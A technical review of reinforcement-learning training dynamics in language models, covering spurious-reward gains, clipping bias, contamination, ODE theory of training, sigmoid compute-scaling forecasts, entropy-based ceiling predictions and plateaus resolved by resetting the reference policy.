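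Much of the gain came with more frequent use of Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

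Most of the biases above can't explain why rewarding answers by coin flip would favour code. The advantage is independent of the answer and averages zero, so mismatched software and length normalisation both leave the average gradient at zero. Adam can't explain it either if the coin is fair, because swapping heads and tails reverses every gradient and therefore every update.

Clipping can break this balance, and Shao and colleagues proposed it as the explanation. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit when it rises to 1.2%. A token above 83% can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Random updates can therefore raise common tokens further than rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, or made only one update per batch so that it never applied, the consistent gain disappeared.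 Some unclipped runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed, as one would expect from noise with no overall direction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. Their unclipped runs are better evidence than this ratio, which compares only average absolute sizes. Under random rewards the unclipped part is mostly noise, whose sum over $n$ independent terms grows like $\sqrt n$, while the sum of a consistent bias grows like $n$. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise per term would therefore overtake it after about 290 terms.

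Chen and colleagues argue instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their learning signal. But by their formula, models of any strength lose, on average, all the signal that correct rewards would have given to the right answers. Their argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they would improve on average.

Contamination is a separate explanation for the gains. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen-Math models had probably seen much of MATH-500 before, so the gains may reflect memorised solutions that training brought out. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, the various weak and spurious rewards changed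 accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues reply that a distilled Llama model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. But they say the models it derives from were also contaminated on this benchmark, so memorisation remains possible. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and algorithmic details.

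Work from 2026 hasn't settled the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include questions on which the model improved for other reasons. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation, whereas they had left the exact mechanism open in the original. They also warn that large gains on Qwen models can occur without real improvement in ability. None of this contradicts the neutral prediction for unclipped updates, which rules out a preferred direction but not large random movements.

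### Rules that jump and prompts that change

If an update rule is discontinuous, the ODE may have no ordinary solution. A differential inclusion, $\dot\theta\in H(\theta)$, replaces the single velocity at each point with a set of allowed velocities. At a jump, the set includes the velocities on both sides and all their weighted averages. For example, a developer might switch on a strong KL penalty only when the divergence exceeds a limit. Below the limit the policy moves outward, and above it the penalty pushes it back. The policy can rest on the boundary because a weighted average of the two velocities can be zero. Ratio clipping also makes the gradient jump, but averaging over many answers often smooths this out.

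When the mix of prompts changes on a fixed schedule, the right equation is a time-varying ODE, $\dot\theta=h(\theta,t)$, whose rest points can move. If a stable rest point moves at speed $u$ and the restoring slope is $-a$, the policy trails it by about $u/a$. If a rule instead drops prompts once the current policy solves them, the mix depends on $\theta$, so the ordinary mean field already accounts for it.

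### The theorem's conditions in practice

| Condition | Does practice meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The steps sum to infinity | No, since runs end after hundreds or thousands of updates | The policy may stop well short of a rest point |
| The squared steps have a finite sum | Only because runs end; a constant step would violate it | The policy can keep fluctuating around a rest point |
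| Errors average zero given the past | Rarely; *s³* is typical in using low-precision and slightly old samples | Persistent bias moves rest points, and staleness can destabilise them |
| The noise has limited variance | Usually, with bounded rewards, but large probability ratios can inflate it | A few samples can dominate an update |
| The mean field is Lipschitz | Plausible on bounded regions for smooth networks, but not at hard thresholds | Jumps call for a differential inclusion |
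| The parameters stay bounded | Not guaranteed, though weight decay and a KL penalty help | The policy may converge while its logits go to infinity |
| The mean field doesn't change over time | Not with scheduled changes to prompts or rewards | The policy follows a moving target |
| The mean field is a gradient, which rules out cycles | Yes for exact REINFORCE, but not in general for GRPO with length normalisation or for jointly trained models | The theorem alone can't exclude cycles |

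## Do long training runs level off where the theory predicts?

Long runs level off, and a curve fitted to the first half of a stable run can closely forecast the second half, but that curve isn't derived from the ODE. With a correct checker, separate prompts and no KL penalty, the ODE leads to 100% success on every prompt that the model can solve at all. In practice, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours levelled off near 65% on held-out problems.

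### A forecast at 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. Every 100 updates they measured the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

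where $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ the initial success rate and $A$ the ceiling. Half of the total gain has arrived by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape.

In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 7,400 updates. A fit to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the results over the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours followed the forecast closely. Results for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also followed their forecast when training continued from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

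The forecast was easier than the length of the run might lead readers to expect, because most of the improvement came early. By the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and 98% at 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about 3 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues allow an error of 0.02 in any fitted ceiling, based on three repeats of a smaller run. The result is therefore good evidence that a stable run keeps flattening instead of collapsing, but weaker evidence that anyone can compute the ceiling long before the curve bends.

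The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, or at 0.74 when the fit began at 5,000 hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the sigmoid's ceiling can't be identified reliably unless a run is long enough to level off, and it fits a straight line in log compute instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the sigmoid to the cumulative share of training problems solved. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped random halves of the data, but they still treat the true ceiling as unobservable.

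Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. After update 200, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code bent toward a plateau. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

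### Which changes moved the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues' comparisons of training recipes also test the theory, because the mean field suggests which recipe changes should move the endpoint and which should only change how fast training reaches it.

| Change | Fitted ceiling | What the mean field suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing advantages by the prompt's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all | Similar | Same endpoint, different speed |
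| More precise arithmetic in the final layer, early recipe | 0.52 to 0.61 | Less bias, so the endpoint can move |
| Batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Less noise, same endpoint |
| Token limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 | 0.610 to 0.645 | More problems become solvable |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.61 to 0.71 | A different policy, so a different endpoint |

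The batch-size result is the hardest to explain, because larger batches leave the mean field unchanged in the simplest theory. Any effect on the ceiling therefore has to come from the finite step size, the optimiser, or how well the model generalises to new problems. The clipping range also affected the ceiling in DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. Raising the upper limit increased the ceiling up to a point and then reduced it, as one might expect of a setting that biases the updates.

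Most of these differences shrank once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe. Reverting any single choice, including the precise arithmetic, then mainly affected speed and left the ceiling within the error margin. The early recipe was unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers were hitting the length limit. Its low ceiling may therefore reflect the start of a breakdown rather than a rest point.

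### Does the curve have the right shape?

If every update raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, the success rate follows a logistic curve in the number of updates, and the share of wrong answers falls exponentially late in training. Suk and Duan's lower bound on success has this form if alignment and distance moved stay constant. Under the GRPO equation and REINFORCE, the share of wrong answers falls much more slowly late in training, because the updates shrink as success approaches 100%.

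The next table compares the three on a two-answer prompt. Each starts at 50% success, and $T$ is the time it takes to reach 90%.

| Time | Wrong answers, constant log-odds drift | Wrong answers, GRPO with large groups | Wrong answers, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $2T$ | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| $4T$ | 0.015% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| $8T$ | 0.000002% | 0.22% | 1.0% |

Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid is logistic in the logarithm of compute, so it also approaches its limit slowly. For large compute $C$, it is approximately $A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. If compute is proportional to the number of updates $t$, REINFORCE corresponds to $B=1$, and GRPO with large groups, for which *Rate or Fate?* derives a $1/t^2$ tail, corresponds to $B=2$. The fitted values of $B$ are between 1.65 and 2.44 for mathematics, and the single fitted value for code is 1.09.

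This match is weak. Khatri and colleagues used groups of 8 to 32 answers, and with small groups the GRPO tail eventually becomes $1/t$. The measured curve is also an average over held-out problems, and its exponent depends on the ceiling fitted along with it. The beginning doesn't match at all, because an ODE solution starts with a roughly straight rise, while a sigmoid with $B$ above 1 starts flat. Khatri and colleagues did see a nearly linear rise during the first pass through the data, but left it out of their fits.

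Cheng and colleagues derive the sigmoid and the straight line from a policy-gradient ODE. Their model first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer, and their theorem covers a single training prompt. Each formula's error is at most proportional to $w^2$ over a range of success probabilities of width $w$. They calculate errors below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points. But any smooth curve has a straight-line approximation with an error of order $w^2$, so the theorem explains why these fits work over a limited range but does not identify a particular mechanism as the cause.

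### Three prompts and one average

Averaging over prompts hides much of the remaining difference. For example, suppose three prompts all start at 20% success, and their log-odds rise at constant rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 per unit of time. Each prompt's success rate follows a logistic curve, which rises more slowly for the harder prompts. The last column shows a single prompt that also starts at 20% but follows the GRPO equation.

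| Time | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of the three | One GRPO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 53% | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| 6 | 94% | 83% | 60% | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 97% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The last two columns never differ by more than 3 points, although they come from different equations. By time 40 the GRPO prompt has about 350 times as many wrong answers left as the other, but both success rates are above 99.7%, so no ordinary evaluation would tell them apart.

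The mix of prompt difficulties can also determine the exponent of the power-law tail. Under GRPO with large groups, a prompt with a small starting success rate $s$ needs about $2/\sqrt s$ units of ODE time to reach even odds. If a fraction $\sqrt x$ of prompts start below success rate $x$, then about $2/t$ of all prompts are still below even odds at time $t$. The average failure rate therefore falls as $1/t$, even though each prompt's own failure rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$.

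A false ceiling can arise in the same way. If two of three GRPO prompts start with a success rate of 20% and the third starts at one in a million, the average climbs to about 67% by time 40 and then barely moves until almost time 2,000, when the third prompt is solved. A sigmoid fitted before then would have a ceiling near 67%, while the ODE's endpoint is 100%.

*EdgeBench* (2026) offers an analogy from a different kind of learning. It tracks the best scores models reach as they spend longer interacting with a task's environment. The averaged scores fit a sigmoid in log time, while single tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks.

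### Entropy and the ceiling

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, predict the plateau from the policy's entropy $H$, its average uncertainty about the next token. Across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, validation accuracy closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

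On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the accuracy gain. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. At zero entropy, the formula gives an accuracy of $b-a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the ceiling for a given model and data set.

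A policy with zero entropy always gives the same answer to a given question, so $b-a$ is roughly the share of questions it would answer correctly. The formula doesn't explain how the policy settles on right answers for some questions and wrong answers for others.

Cui and colleagues do explain why entropy falls. For a policy with separate logits, one policy-gradient step changes it by approximately

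$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)A(y)\bigr),$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage. Entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages, and it rises when a rare answer does. On a two-answer prompt, raising the right answer's probability from 10% to 50% therefore increases entropy and accuracy together, the opposite of the fitted formula. The formula can't hold for every prompt separately. It describes an average in which prompts that the model already tends to get right probably dominate.

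Entropy also doesn't determine accuracy by itself. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 and found almost identical entropy at each update, yet the larger batch scored much better on other benchmarks throughout. Cui and colleagues found that restricting the updates responsible for most of the entropy loss kept entropy higher and improved accuracy. They caution that researchers using other models or data from other policies have seen different patterns. The ceiling $b-a$ is therefore best understood as a forecast for one unchanged training set-up.

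### Plateaus that ended after a reset

Changing the set-up can restart progress. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive runs. When scores stalled or fell, they often replaced the KL penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's running averages. In later runs, they also added new kinds of data, increased the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 32, and doubled the context window to 16,000 tokens.

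The first reset gives the cleanest comparison. When the first run continued unchanged, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. With a reset and otherwise identical settings, validation scores kept rising. The reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, so we can't tell which change mattered. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding over its starting point. The 54.8% gain on logic puzzles is harder to interpret because the original model often lost marks on easy puzzles for using the wrong answer format.

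The runs are unlikely to have stalled at the KL penalty's ideal rest point. With $\beta = 0.0001$, that point is a success rate of practically 100% on any prompt the model ever solves. *Scaling Up RL* nevertheless reports that the penalty increasingly dominated the loss. A few extreme tokens could cause this under GRPO's usual penalty. If the policy has made a token 100,000 times rarer than under the reference, the penalty for sampling it is about 10 even at this $\beta$.

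Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a plateau can also be a long delay before a run reaches the best policy. In their example every answer has its own logit, the gradients are exact, and the best answers start with a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE first raises the probability of answers that are more common but slightly worse. Expected reward keeps rising while the best answer becomes rare, a pattern they call coverage collapse. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the run must pass through a policy under which the best answer's probability is exponentially small in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The wait for recovery is correspondingly long, and a KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent it.

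Regularly resetting the reference policy helps because it allows a stronger penalty for moving away from it. Each round then has a nearby target that gradient steps can reach quickly, and the best answer stays common enough to learn from. With a fixed reference, a penalty weak enough to permit the best policy is too weak to keep the best answer common enough during training.

This example depends on graded rewards. If a checker gives only 1 or 0, the expected reward on a prompt equals the total probability of its best answers, so this probability can't collapse while the reward rises. Collapse on one prompt would then require interference from other prompts. The theorem is more relevant to the coding and puzzle tasks in *Scaling Up RL*, because many of them gave partial credit, but nobody has shown that coverage collapse caused those stalls.

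### Direction, shape and location

A theory of training can correctly predict whether success rises or falls, the shape of the curve, or where the curve ends. The evidence on these three kinds of prediction differs a great deal.

| Kind of agreement | Best evidence in language models | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Accuracy rose, stalled or collapsed according to the sign of $J$, as *Rate or Fate?* predicted | 3 billion parameters, 1,410 updates |
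| Shape | A sigmoid fitted to early results matched later ones, but several mechanisms can produce that shape | 8 billion parameters and Llama-4 Scout, up to 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Location | In a controlled task with a diversity bonus, the calculated rest point was within about 0.01 of the trained model's | 9 billion parameters, two group sizes |

At the largest scale, developers can extrapolate a run's plateau from its history, but none of these studies calculated the plateau beforehand from the reward, the starting policy and the update rule. That calculation would require the starting success rate on each prompt, including prompts where success is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, and a model of how learning on one prompt affects the others.
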